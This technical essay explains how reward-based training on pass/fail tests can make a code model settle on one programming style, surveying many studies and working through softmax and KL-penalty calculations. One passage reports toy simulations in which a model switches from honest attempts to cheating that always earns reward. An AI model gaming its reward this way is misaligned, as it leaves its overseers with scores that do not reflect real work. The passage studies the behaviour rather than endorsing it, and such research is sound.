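Measuring the starting model's pass rate for each style would test this hypothesis most directly, but nilenso doesn't report those rates. A researcher could draw many samples for each problem, sort them by style, and compare how often each style type-checks and passes on the same problem. If the hypothesis is right, library-based programs should fail type-checking more often, and wrong names and argument orders should account for most of the difference. Correcting just those errors should then close most of the gap.

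Another test would be to include the library's function signatures in the model's prompt throughout training. A signature gives the types of a function's inputs and output. For example, the signature of `List.map` is `('a -> 'b) -> 'a list -> 'b list`. If the model avoids library functions because it gets their names or types wrong, it should keep using them more than a model trained without the signatures.

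Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did something similar, but to help their model get started in OCaml. They showed some of the model's faulty programs to a stronger one, asked it for 10 to 20 sentences of advice, and put that advice before every training problem. They left the advice out during evaluation, but it may still have influenced which functions the model learned to use. This is another reason to be careful about attributing the fall in library errors to the reward alone.

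### When a rewarded habit breaks a rule

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, report a case in which a habit associated with high scores seems to have spread too far. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write tools for language models. Each tool consisted of a Python function and a separate description of the function's name and inputs. The name in the description had to match a function in the code, or nothing could call the tool.

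In an early version of the training, tools that split their work among several helper functions tended to score well at steps 3 to 5. Over the first five steps, the share of tools with a mismatched name fell from 23.4% to zero. It rose to 13.5% at step 6 because the model had begun to write elaborate sets of helpers in which no function had the name given in the description. The average score on the test questions fell from 66% at step 5 to 33% at step 7, largely because tools that failed the format checks automatically scored zero.

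Tam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate helper functions with high reward, and that this habit overrode the naming rule. nilenso's model similarly overused its recursive helpers.

However, the tool-making study rewarded more than correctness. Its reward combined format checks, test results and a score from a judging model, whose instructions favoured "well-decomposed functions". The judge may have encouraged the helpers as much as the tests did. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that when combined rewards give all tokens the same advantage, credit from other rewards can outweigh the penalty for a mistake. Its example is a database query that reads from a nonexistent table called `telefone` instead of the real table, `phone`.

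Another possible cause of the collapse is that, just after step 5, the researchers replaced the model that tried out the tools with a newer copy. This probably explains little of the drop, since tools that passed the format checks scored almost as well as before, averaging 5.26 correct answers out of 8 compared with 5.44. Tam and colleagues don't report how many tools used the helpers at each step, so it is hard to tell how closely the spread of the helpers matched the rise in naming errors.

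## What happens when two styles are equally correct?

When two styles pass the tests equally often, the reward favours neither. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, any division of probability among the correct answers is optimal, provided the wrong answers get none. If all their solutions are correct, a model that always uses recursion earns the same reward as one that uses it half the time. The training method might still determine the mix of styles, because common update rules tend to favour whichever correct style the model already uses more.

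### How a lead grows

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The effect is easiest to see if we pretend that the model chooses among a few whole programs in the same way:

probability of a program = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the programs

Training moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For this simple model, calculus gives:

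change in score = learning rate × probability × advantage

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The advantage here is the program's reward minus the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The probability appears because the model learns from its own samples, so a program it writes three times as often has three times as much influence on the update.

Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. Two correct programs have the same advantage, so:

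change in log(p₁ ÷ p₂) = learning rate × advantage × (p₁ − p₂)

As long as the model sometimes fails, a correct program has a positive advantage, and training makes the more common of two correct programs even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a model solves a problem with recursion 30% of the time and with library functions 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. The average reward is 0.40, so both kinds of solution have an advantage of 0.60. With a learning rate of 1, the score for recursion rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18, and the score for library functions by 0.06. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 3.0 to 3.0 × e^0.12, which is about 3.4. The table repeats this calculation over nine updates.

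| Updates | Solved with recursion | Solved with library functions | Failed | Ratio of recursion to library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 38% | 11% | 50% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 56% | 13% | 31% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 74% | 11% | 15% | 6.4 |
| 9 | 81% | 10% | 9% | 8.2 |

The library solution never fails a test, yet its share peaks at about 13% and then falls to slightly below its starting level. Early on, library and recursive solutions both replace failing ones. Later, few failures are left to replace, and recursive solutions grow partly by replacing library ones.

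The growth slows as the model improves, because the advantage of a correct program shrinks. After nine updates the advantage is 0.09. It would take roughly 50 more updates to bring the failures down to 1%, and the ratio would then be about 23. If the model solved the problem every time, the advantage would be zero and the mix of styles would stop changing. GRPO reduces the slowdown by dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which at a 90% pass rate turns 0.10 into about 0.33. But at a 99% pass rate, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure, and the model learns nothing from them.

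*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves a general version of this result. In the limit of very small steps, the probability of any option with less than the highest reward falls to zero. If two options share the highest reward, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing in favour of the one that started out more likely.

The paper leaves open whether the leading option eventually gets all the probability, but a short argument suggests that it does. The updates don't change the sum of all the scores, because the advantages, weighted by probability, add up to zero. They also don't change the difference in e^(−score) between two equally good options, so the rarer one's score can't rise above a fixed limit. As the failing options' scores fall without limit, the leading option's score must rise without limit to keep the sum constant.

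### Why failures matter

The earlier claim that training favours neither of two styles that pass equally often assumes the model can learn only which style to choose. If each style always passes half the time, both have an advantage of zero and neither gains on average. In the example above, one style gains because the model can also learn to replace failing programs with working ones, and the replacements come disproportionately from the more common kind of working program. A real model presumably does some of both, so the simple calculation probably overstates the effect.

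A program that starts out more likely can extend its lead for a while, even over one that passes more often. Suppose the recursive program in the example passed only 80% of the time, perhaps because of a flaky test, while the library program always passed. The average reward would be 0.34. The recursive score would rise by 0.30 × 0.46, or about 0.14, and the library score by 0.10 × 0.66, or about 0.07, so the recursive program's lead would grow.

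Young and colleagues at Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, simulated a similar case. The model could attempt tasks honestly, which worked 80% of the time, or cheat in a way that always earned the reward. When cheating started out rare enough, the model first learned to be honest, then switched to cheating with more training, because the option with the higher reward always wins eventually under these idealised updates. So a short training run could favour a common coding style over a more reliable one, while a longer run from the same starting model could favour the reliable one.

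### Styles that start level

If two equally correct styles start with the same probability, the formula predicts no change in their ratio. But a real update uses a limited number of samples, which often don't divide evenly between the styles. If a group contains four passing programs and each is equally likely to use recursion or library functions, the chance of a two-two split is 37.5%. Otherwise, one style gets more credit by luck. That makes it slightly more common in the next group, where it is likely to get more credit again. A later group can cancel an early lead, but on average the updates reinforce it.

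In Geodesic's simulations, two options had the same reward and a third had a lower one. With exact updates, the good option that started out more likely came to dominate. The group then simulated 20 runs with updates estimated from random samples, each starting with the two good options equally likely. The runs ended with quite different mixes. The spread was smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate, because each update was closer to the exact update.

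Lochab and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy version of GRPO with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started with equal probability, one came to dominate in each of five runs. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the first output dominated in all five runs. At least in this toy setting, even a modest preference in the starting model was enough to make the dominant output predictable.

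A coding model trains on thousands of problems, so much of the luck should average out if each problem has its own scores. However, all the problems share the model's parameters, so a style that gets ahead by luck in the first few batches could become a general habit. Such luck may have influenced nilenso's single successful run.

### From toy models to language models

Young and colleagues write that their toy models "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave this way. To test this directly, they suggest fine-tuning a model to show a harmless trait that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning. Researchers would vary how often the trait appears before reinforcement learning and measure how common it is afterward.

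The experiments in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* partly address this question. The researchers first fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The underlying questions were the same under both labels. They then trained the model with GRPO on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

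The model ended up answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses them. Models from two other families and a 27-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The name "Alice" spread even though the reward did not depend on it. A coding habit could spread in the same way because it appears alongside working code.

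In a variant closer to a difference in style, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. After training on B questions, which the Chinese-reasoning character answered, the model always used Chinese on those questions but sometimes went back to English on A questions. So a habit that training reinforces on one kind of problem may spread only partly to another.

But these experiments don't test whether training comes to favor one of two equally rewarded characters. Alice won because she earned more reward than Bob, who refused the training questions and earned nothing. The paper's tie-breaking result is a mathematical one about fixed options with adjustable weights. Testing it in a language model would require two characters who answer the training questions equally well, with one of them more common at the start.

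### Why a KL penalty should preserve the mix

In theory, a KL penalty keeps ties as they were. Training with the penalty tries to maximise the average reward minus *c* times the KL divergence from the starting model, where *c* is the penalty's coefficient. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one program to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every program:

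reward − c × log(new probability ÷ starting probability)

Rearranging it gives:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ c) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor exp(reward ÷ c) is the weight e^(βr) from the covariance rule, with β equal to 1/c. Two programs with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the starting model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also concludes that the optimum preserves the starting model's distribution within each level of reward.

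With a pass/fail reward and a coefficient of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor for correct programs is e^25, or about 72 billion. As the coefficient approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded responses that the starting model could already produce, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Under a pass/fail reward, this removes the starting model's failures and leaves its correct programs in their original proportions.

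This limits how far style can drift. In the earlier example, four rounds of retraining raised the share of recursive solutions from 30% to 80%. Removing the starting model's failures raises it only to 43%, the share reached after the first round, and at the exact optimum, more training on the same problems would not increase it.

### What could push training past the limit

The limit of 43% assumes a KL penalty. Some developers leave the penalty out to allow larger changes to the model, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Without it, the mix of styles depends on the path training takes.

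Even with a KL penalty, the incentive to keep the mix can be very weak. In the same example, a model that wrote only correct recursive programs would have a KL divergence about 0.85 higher than one that kept the 43% mix. With nilenso's coefficient of 0.01, that would add a penalty of about 0.0085, against a reward of 1 for a pass. Imperfect training could easily miss the optimum by that much. The measured effects of stronger penalties depend partly on the starting model.

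Shared parameters could also push a habit beyond the limit. The exact optimum is separate for each problem, so a habit from one problem doesn't affect the next. The retraining example, however, reached 80% by assuming that the habit carries over.

Some training schemes also reset the reference model. The calculation in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* includes repeated rounds in which the result of one round becomes the reference for the next. Resetting alone wouldn't make the model favor one of two equally correct styles, because each round would still multiply the probabilities of equally good programs by the same factor. But if the style had already drifted for another reason, the penalty would no longer pull it back to the original after a reset.

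Researchers disagree about what pushes a model to concentrate on one of several equally correct styles. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximising the average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. But the update rule also seems to matter. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that natural gradient ascent maximises the same average reward but leaves the ratio between equally good options unchanged. After training for a time *t*, it multiplies each starting probability by e^(t × reward). This is the same formula as the KL-penalised optimum with a coefficient of 1/t, even though natural gradient ascent uses no penalty.

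In the simple model, an early lead grows because ordinary gradient steps are applied to softmax scores, so rewarding correct code does not make that growth inevitable. Real training uses shared parameters and optimisers such as AdamW, and follows neither idealised rule exactly. Young and colleagues list other ways of parameterising the model as an open question. Until someone runs the test with a harmless trait, it is hard to say how much of this drift to expect in a coding model.

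### When the rare option is the better one

Sampling can disadvantage a rare option even if it would earn more reward. An option that a model chooses 1% of the time is missing from about 92% of groups of eight samples, and training on those groups can only reinforce the alternatives.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in text puzzles with small models trained from scratch. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a locked chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The key can also fail by chance, but after two failures the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining data showed anyone switching to the hammer after two failures. They then used GRPO without a KL penalty to reward the models for opening the chest.

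Nine of ten runs with groups of four learned to make the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the pretraining games, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training in those runs also reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key usually worked, so the model kept getting credit for using it, even though the hammer was the better choice.

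Whether a run learned the switch depended on how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and succeeded. The researchers could estimate this number from the starting model before training. A run had about a 10% chance of learning the switch with 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a 90% chance with 80. A second success in the same group added little, so with a fixed number of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones. For the most frequent switch, nine of ten runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only three of ten did with groups of 64.

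More training could reverse the outcome. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions. With a KL penalty, a run needed about 50% more successful groups. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and training settings, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have not tested it on a large pretrained model or on code.

Learning also tended to be all or nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in the other 19 for some of them. In one run, the model learned to switch on an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative during training, apparently because it had learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles. If coding habits spread in the same way, a model might adopt or abandon a style across many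 kinds of problem at once.

Imperative solutions from nilenso's model fell from 7% to 2%, as we would expect if training made a minority style rarer. The move away from library functions is harder to explain this way, because the starting model used them often. But the effect depends on how common each style was among the samples that earned a reward. Only about two in ten of the starting model's programs compiled, so library calls could have been common in its code overall but rare in the code that worked. If so, recursion would have had an early lead that grew during training, and any gap in pass rates would also have favoured it.

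## How does the starting model's training data decide which style wins?

In the calculations so far, a style's success has depended on how often its code passes and how common the style is at the start. Both depend on the starting model's training data, which developers rarely publish in full. To get around this, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models on data they had chosen, then rewarded them only for correct answers.

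### Three formats for the same answer

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of them learned from general mathematical text and code, plus one or more large sets of solved problems. Each set had its own format, so the researchers could tell which set an answer resembled.

The first set, TinyGSM, has 12.3 million problems with solutions in Python. Each solution is a function with a fixed name, like this one:

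```python
def simple_math_problem() -> int:
    """
    A box holds 12 pens. Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens.
    How many pens does she have left?
    """
    pens_bought = 12 * 3
    pens_left = pens_bought - 5
    result = pens_left
    return result
```

The text between the triple quotation marks is a docstring, a description for human readers that has no effect on the result. In TinyGSM, the docstring repeats the question.

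OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, also in Python, but each is a few lines of code between a pair of tags rather than a function. OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary prose, each with the final number in a box. Below, "function", "tagged" and "prose" refer to the three datasets' formats.

During reinforcement learning, the models solved school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K. An answer earned 1 if its final number was right and 0 otherwise. In the two code formats, the model only had to set up the calculation because a computer ran the code to get the number, but in prose it had to do the arithmetic itself. The choice between the two code formats is therefore closer to a choice of coding style than the choice between prose and code, which is partly a choice of method.

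These are mathematics tasks, though, and most of the programs are a few lines of arithmetic. Such programs rarely need recursion or list functions, so the experiment can't show which of the two a model would come to prefer.

### One format takes over

Most of the runs used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO compares each sample's reward with a second model's estimate of the expected reward, rather than with the rewards of other samples in a group, as GRPO does.

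Zhao and colleagues found that the model quickly converged on one format for every mixture of formats they tried. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets converged on the function format in less than one pass through the training problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during that shift. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, although the most common answer among 64 samples was right more often.

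The winning format was usually the one the starting model got right most often. The table shows three of the runs.

| Model and its solved problems | Most common format at the start | Most accurate format at the start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged (62%, against 28% for function) | Function | Function |
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged (similar shares) | Function | Tagged |
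| 1 billion parameters; all three sets | Not prose, which was the rarest | Function | Prose |

The first run fits the covariance rule, because the more accurate format overtook a more common one. A lead of 62% to 28% is not especially hard to overturn. If the function format passed twice as often, it would be ahead after two rounds of the simple retraining procedure described earlier.

In the second run, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of tagged data in pretraining. The model started reinforcement learning with a similar mix of formats, and its function answers were again more accurate than its tagged ones, but this time the tagged format won. The model ended up less accurate than in the first run, and its accuracy fell again near the end of training. They call this a failure of the training.

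The same two formats won when the researchers repeated both runs with GRPO, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. The extra data must have changed something that the starting shares and accuracies don't capture, but the paper doesn't identify what. Measuring each style's pass rate in the starting model, the test suggested earlier for nilenso's model, could therefore predict the wrong winner.

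The larger model's result is even harder to explain with the simple rules. Prose was its rarest format at the start and was less accurate than the function format, yet prose won. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose, while a smaller one depends on simple, predictable code. The simple rules treat each style's pass rate as fixed. If the larger model improved faster in prose than in code, prose could have won despite starting behind.

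In the OCaml case, nilenso's model was also small, so a larger model trained on the same data with the same reward might settle on a different style.

### How the training method changes the outcome

With PPO and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets ended up writing only function-format answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.01 preserved some prose answers. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001.

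The theory of the KL penalty predicts this direction, but it also predicts that more of the mix would survive. With GRPO, however, the model converged on the function format even with a coefficient of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their GRPO software applied the penalty as a separate term in the objective instead of deducting it from the reward. nilenso also used GRPO with a coefficient of 0.01, so its penalty may have done little to preserve the starting model's use of library functions.

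One GRPO run seemed about to settle on prose, then abruptly switched to the function format. Accuracy dropped during the switch and recovered afterwards. If the researchers had stopped the run before the switch, they would have reported prose as the winning style.

They also tried expert iteration, which is close to the retraining procedure in the earlier example, with 64 answers per problem in each round and duplicates removed. After three rounds, the mix of formats had shifted only modestly. According to the paper, this is probably because each round retrained the original model instead of the model from the previous round. Removing duplicates may also have slowed the shift, since an answer that a format produced many times counted only once.

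### The docstring and the quotation mark

The result closest to style drift comes from a 150-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained on TinyGSM alone and then gave the usual reinforcement learning. The model had learned only the function format, so any change in style had to happen within that format.

The model's answers became more uniform as its accuracy rose. More answers copied the question into the docstring, and fewer had extra comments. Python accepts either single or double quotation marks around a docstring. The model had used both before training but settled on single ones.

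The reward could not have measured any of this directly, because a docstring and its quotation marks don't affect the number a function returns. But the docstring might help indirectly. A language model writes from beginning to end, so copying the question into it puts the relevant numbers and wording just before the calculation. If that helps the model set up the sum, answers with a full docstring will pass more often and training will reinforce them.

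The choice of quotation mark probably can't help in the same way, so it is the clearest example here of a purely stylistic habit becoming uniform. This could have happened in at least two ways. The more common mark may have extended its lead even though programs with either mark passed equally often, as in the previous section's calculations. Or one mark may have appeared more often with better code in the TinyGSM data, in which case crediting whole programs for that code would have spread the mark too.

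The starting model's accuracy with each kind of mark would help to tell these apart, but the paper doesn't report it. GRPO produced nearly identical trends from the same starting model, which suggests that the outcome was already likely before reinforcement learning began and didn't depend on which samples happened to be drawn.

### Training on coin flips

A habit can also spread when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. One gave each answer a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1, and another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution.

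The trained models attempted MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. The random reward raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

The researchers traced much of this to a habit they call code reasoning. The model often writes Python in the middle of an answer and then writes what the code would output, though it can't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

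With the reward for wrong answers, and with one for merely putting an answer in a box, code use rose to around 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. (The share varied during training. At step 150 it was 93% with the box reward, 86% with the wrong-answer reward and 82% with the random one.)

The extra code probably caused some of the gain in accuracy. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared when they rewarded only those without Python.

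The reward for correct answers, which most resembles correctness-only training for code, affected style differently. Code use rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in prose. By step 150 the model used code on 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325. It had switched from code to prose on 160 problems and from prose to code on 72. The study's breakdown implies that about 82% of its prose answers were correct at that point, compared with about 74% of its code answers, so prose had replaced code as the more accurate style.

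A real model can shift toward one style and then reverse direction if the other style overtakes the first. This differs from the retraining example, in which an early gain for one style lasted after the other had caught up. Comparing a model only before and after training can therefore miss most of what happened to its style.

### Why other models reacted differently

The useless rewards rarely helped models from other families. Llama and OLMo models, made by Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute this to what the models had learned in pretraining. Several of them, including every Llama model tested, never wrote code for these problems before reinforcement learning, which is presumably why the training did not bring out that habit.

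Two other models used code even more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B but were bad at it.

| Starting model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Code use when correct answers earned the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 28% | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% | Fell |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% | Fell |

The same kind of reward therefore initially increased code use in one model and reduced it in two others, each time favouring the approach the model was better at. For Qwen2.5-7B, problems on which the model switched from code to prose accounted for 94% of the improvement, averaged over the rewards that changed its approach. This is good evidence for the covariance rule, and it comes from models that the researchers had not built to test it. Rewarding correct OCaml could likewise encourage recursion in one model and library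 calls in another.

### The dispute over random rewards

It is still unclear why random rewards would favour any habit. A random reward is as likely to credit an answer as to penalise it, so increases and decreases in the answer's probability should cancel out. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, GRPO's cap on how far a single update can usefully move a token's probability, upsets this balance. They gave clipping a more central place in a February 2026 revision.

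The cap is relative to a token's old probability. With a typical setting, there is no further benefit from raising the probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 5% reaches the cap at 6%, but a token at 90% can't reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones, which favours whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, code use no longer rose in the same way and accuracy didn't reliably improve. However, the runs without clipping were erratic, and some improved by chance.

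Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this account. When they trained the same Qwen model on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its direct contribution to learning was far too small to explain the gains. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They argue that random rewards do less damage when a model already gets most of the training problems right.

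Chen, Li and colleagues also found that clipping made the model's output less random, concentrating it on answers that were already likely. The two studies disagree mainly about whether this explains the rise in accuracy. If clipping does have this effect, an already common coding habit could spread even if it passes no more tests than the alternatives. But this can't easily explain why nilenso's model moved away from library calls, which the starting model used often.

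Other researchers question the accuracy gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that results on Qwen models are unreliable because the models' pretraining data included benchmark problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's layers and concludes that training on useless rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers. If so, some of the apparent improvement is recall. The rise in code use would still be real, because the researchers who measured it searched for the word "python" in all answers, right or wrong.

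The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control for experiments of this kind. This control would be easy to add to the OCaml experiment. If a copy of nilenso's model trained on random rewards also started writing recursive helpers, then the reward for passing tests could not be the whole reason for the change.

### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity, whereas all of the studies above judge a model by what it writes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. This model is a general-purpose relative of nilenso's starting model and has the same number of parameters. They then compared 13 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between the start and step 600.

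The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 12,288 features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as a line break. They used the same features for every checkpoint, so they could follow each feature through training.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the layers nearest the output. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the marks that set off mathematical notation. The features that weakened responded to things like the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, before most of the improvement in reasoning occurred.

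The reward required some of this formatting, since the answer had to appear inside a tag or a box. The share of responses that put it there rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy under the reward's own rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but when the researchers accepted correct answers in any format, it rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. So most of the measured gain came from putting answers in the required format, which isn't style drift in the sense used here. The paragraph breaks and step markers are better candidates for style drift because the reward didn't require them, but they may have spread along with the required format.

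Du and colleagues also strengthened the same features artificially in the untrained model. This raised its accuracy under the reward's rule to 19.2%, about as high as reinforcement learning had raised it. A small change near the output seems able to alter how a model presents its work without altering much of what it knows. A longer run also improved the reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

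### When more than one style survives

Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always settle on one format. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles. In some puzzles, the model was given a starting number and had to find the result of several operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards suited the first kind and working backwards suited the second, but the model initially chose between the two methods at random.

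After GRPO training on longer puzzles, with a reward only for right answers, the model kept both methods, used the suitable one for each kind of puzzle, and got at least 95% of both kinds right. Models that had learned only one method improved on the puzzles that method suited and made essentially no progress on the others.

The overall share of each method followed the mix of training puzzles. When 90% of the puzzles were of the first kind, about 90% of the model's solutions worked forwards. A change in a model's average style can therefore reflect which problems the developer chose. If most of nilenso's 10,000 problems suited recursion, that could explain some of the shift. But nilenso's model sometimes abandoned working library solutions, which a model that had learned to match its style to the problem would not have done.

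Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during reinforcement learning, which fits the view that this training mainly selects from habits the model already has. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found an exception in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model learned to combine the steps into shortcuts and solved problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even with far more attempts.

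They found something similar when they used GRPO to train an existing 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model could find valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. Whether such shortcuts appeared in the symbol-rewriting model depended on how the pretraining data had organised the simpler steps, so that data still mattered, but as a source of steps that the model could combine into shortcuts.

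The tail-recursive helpers in nilenso's model could have arisen in either way. The starting model could already use pattern matching and simpler forms of recursion, but it may or may not have combined them into such helpers. Sampling a thousand or so programs from it for a handful of problems would show how often it wrote them before reinforcement learning.

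## How uniform does the code become, and do separate training runs agree?

*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measured concentration directly, using a method borrowed from plagiarism detection. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on three collections of Python problems. MBPP contains short tasks for beginners, while Code-Contest and TACO-Cobalt contain harder, competition-style problems. Each model then wrote 200 programs for every test problem.

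### Measuring copies with a plagiarism detector

JPlag, a tool built to catch students who copy each other's code, compared the 200 programs in pairs. It converts each program into a sequence of structural tokens, such as the start of a loop or an assignment, and looks for stretches that two programs share. The result is a similarity between 0 and 1. The diversity score for a problem is:

diversity = 1 − mean similarity over all pairs of programs

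If three programs have pairwise similarities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4. With 200 programs, the mean covers 19,900 pairs.

Renaming a variable doesn't change the structural tokens that JPlag compares, so it doesn't affect the similarity score. In an example from Le Bronnec and colleagues, the task is to find the largest value in a list of mixed types. Two solutions that differ only in their variable names have a JPlag similarity of 1.00, although they share only 45% of their words by a simple overlap measure. A solution with a loop and one that builds a filtered list share 56% of their words, but their JPlag similarity is only 0.68.

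For another problem, deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, JPlag separated the programs into recognisable families. One family kept a growing set of reachable sums, another filled in a table of true and false values, and a third searched recursively. Differences like these matter in the OCaml case. But JPlag's similarity score ignores comments and names, so it would not detect a habit like the uniform quotation marks in the previous section. The score can also be low for two programs that use the same algorithm.

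### A modest narrowing

The researchers compared each trained model with its own starting model on every test problem, for a total of 2,745 comparisons per training method. After correctness-only training, diversity fell in 57.2% of the comparisons and rose in 36.1%. It fell by 0.046 on average, so the average pair of programs became about five percentage points more alike. A second measure of diversity, based on numerical representations of the code, fell in 65.3% of comparisons.

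The code therefore tended to become more uniform, but there were many exceptions. Part of the fall in diversity may also have come from the improvement in accuracy, because the score covers failed programs as well as correct ones. Suppose correct programs are 70% alike, as are failed programs, but a correct program and a failed one are 50% alike. If the pass rate rises from 70% to 80%, fewer pairs combine a correct program with a failed one, and diversity falls by 0.02 even if the correct programs are as varied as before. The actual gain in pass@1 averaged 9.5 points, so an effect of this size could explain some of the fall but probably not all of it. The paper also scores correct programs separately, but only for the trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety the correct programs lost.

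However, the researchers' choice of which copy of each model to evaluate may have hidden some of the narrowing. They kept the copy with the best pass@10 on a separate set of problems. Pass@10 tends to drop when a model repeats itself, so this choice probably favoured copies from before the narrowing was at its worst.

### Credit for the group

Correctness-only training gives credit to every passing program, including the thirtieth copy of the same one. Training for pass@k asks only whether at least one program in a group of *k* passes. In the simplest version, a program's credit is the difference it makes to the group:

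credit = (1 if any program passes) − (1 if any of the other programs passes)

If only one program in the group passes, it gets a credit of 1, because the group would have failed without it. If two or more pass, each gets 0, because removing any one of them would still leave a success, so the model earns nothing by repeating a working solution.

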